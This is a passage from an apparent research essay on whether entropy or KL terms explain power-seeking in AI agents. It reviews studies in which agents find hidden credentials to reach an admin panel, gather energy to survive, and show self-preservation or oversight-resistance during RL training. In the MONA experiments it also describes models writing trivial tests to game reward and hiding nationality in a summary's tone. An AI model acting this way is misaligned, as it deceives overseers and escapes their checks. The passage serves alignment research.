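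The difference can be large when many actions are copies. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent chooses uniformly at random, its action carries only about 0.05 nats of information about the outcome, although its empowerment is log 2, or 0.69 nats. A language-model agent with many wordings for one command and only one for another is in a similar position.

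Song and colleagues estimated effective empowerment from text by training a network to predict which later observations follow from which actions. The network treats different descriptions of the same state as similar. In small text games, its estimates for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with direct calculations.

They then modified a shopping site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use the administration panel. GPT-4o with a memory of one step logged in on 137 of 182 tasks. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The estimate can be negative even though empowerment itself can't. The agent received no reward for logging in, so an observer might call this power-seeking.

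Entropy is a poor explanation for this result, because the agent needed the panel to complete its tasks, and an agent maximizing only task reward would log in as well. Song and colleagues tested existing models instead of training their own, so they could not vary an entropy or KL coefficient. A better test for power-seeking would add tasks that the agent could complete without logging in.

High scores can also come from aimless behavior. On tasks involving a copy of Reddit, a Qwen model left the test site for real websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its score without helping it succeed. In a customer-service test where every model succeeded on 7% of tasks or fewer, smaller models invented varied invalid commands and received varied error messages, which also raised their scores. Across that benchmark, more capable models issued fewer distinct commands. If training had taught them to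 seek entropy in their commands, we would expect them to issue more.

### Survival, steering and instrumental goals

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) tests models including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by having them control agents on a 30-by-30 grid, much like the grids in which maximum-occupancy agents searched for food. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1 and reproducing uses 150, and an agent with no energy dies. The instructions don't include survival as a goal.

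An agent trained on this grid with entropy in its return would learn to gather energy. But these models learned from text and other tasks, so a preference for entropy would have to carry over from that training. Their training text also includes many stories and game descriptions in which characters try to stay alive. If the models gather energy, imitation of those characters is at least as plausible an explanation as a preference for entropy, and this experiment can't distinguish between them.

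In Murphy's experiment, fine-tuned models avoided the letter attached to a toxic answer, and their training method rules out entropy credit more clearly. OpenAI later clarified that it had trained most of these models by supervised learning on human demonstrations and on model responses that people had given the top rating. This method has no return, so an entropy bonus or KL penalty couldn't be added to it. OpenAI didn't specify the method for the smallest model. A preference learned from whole responses could still involve foresight. To test for it, Murphy and a colleague planned to compare prompts where the letter alone was a complete answer with prompts that implied that the model would go on to repeat the toxic text. A model that looks ahead should avoid the letter more strongly in the second case.

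*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, 2026) tested OLMo-3-7B-Think at several points in training on InstrumentalEval, a benchmark for behavior such as self-preservation, resource acquisition and resistance to oversight. The model showed such behavior in 25.0% of cases after supervised fine-tuning, 46.1% near step 200 of RLVR and 11.8% at the end. For a 32-billion-parameter version, Alparslan measured only the endpoints, and the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. The automated judges agreed only moderately, so the changes are more informative than the exact rates.

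An entropy bonus or KL penalty is unlikely to explain this whole pattern. A KL penalty would keep the rate near the reference model's, but the observed rate rose well above its starting point and then fell well below it. An entropy bonus in the loss could make answers more varied, which might raise the rate for a time, but it doesn't reward keeping options open for later. A bonus for future entropy could explain the rise, but the later fall would need another cause. A tester could check these explanations by measuring entropy at each checkpoint and repeating the run with the entropy and KL coefficients set to zero.

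### Training that removes the incentive to invest

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to prevent unwanted investment during training. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the agent maximizes

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgment without seeing what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it still has one to influence the overseer's approval.

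A simple experiment shows an agent making a real investment with no entropy term. On a small grid, the agent earns 1 unit for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 units per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Given a long enough horizon, an agent that maximizes total reward first blocks the camera with a box and then pushes in both. The extra steps reduce the total reward by a few hundredths of a unit, but the second box adds a full unit. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushes in only one box.

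They also trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a programming problem and then code that passes them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests, so its measured reward rose while its code did worse on hidden tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote better code. In another task, the model summarized a loan application and then decided whether to approve it using only the summary. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. A model that ignored nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.4, but the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this by encoding nationality in the tone of the summary. The model trained with MONA stayed near 0.4.

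Farquhar and colleagues kept some details of the language-model training private, so a KL penalty may have contributed. If the return included one, the calculation for the two tools would also apply to the tests. If the reference model passed strict tests 20% of the time and trivial ones 80%, the trained model would lean toward trivial tests even if it could pass both. But trivial tests also made the later reward easier to earn, which is enough to explain the behavior without a KL penalty.

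MONA removes credit for later steps whether that credit comes from task reward, entropy or a KL penalty, so it can't be used to tell investment from entropy-seeking. It leaves credit within a step unchanged. In the programming task, one step was a response of up to 4,096 tokens, so an entropy bonus in the return could still make responses longer. MONA also doesn't stop cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test results. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, partly because an agent can't learn good strategies whose value the overseer fails to see.

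The approval also must not depend on actual outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a frozen model made a decision from the summary, and the approval was the score of that decision. The trained model again hid nationality in the summary's tone, which led the frozen model to make the rewarded decision. A KL penalty in the return would encourage the same kind of summary, since it favors text that the reference model already continues well.
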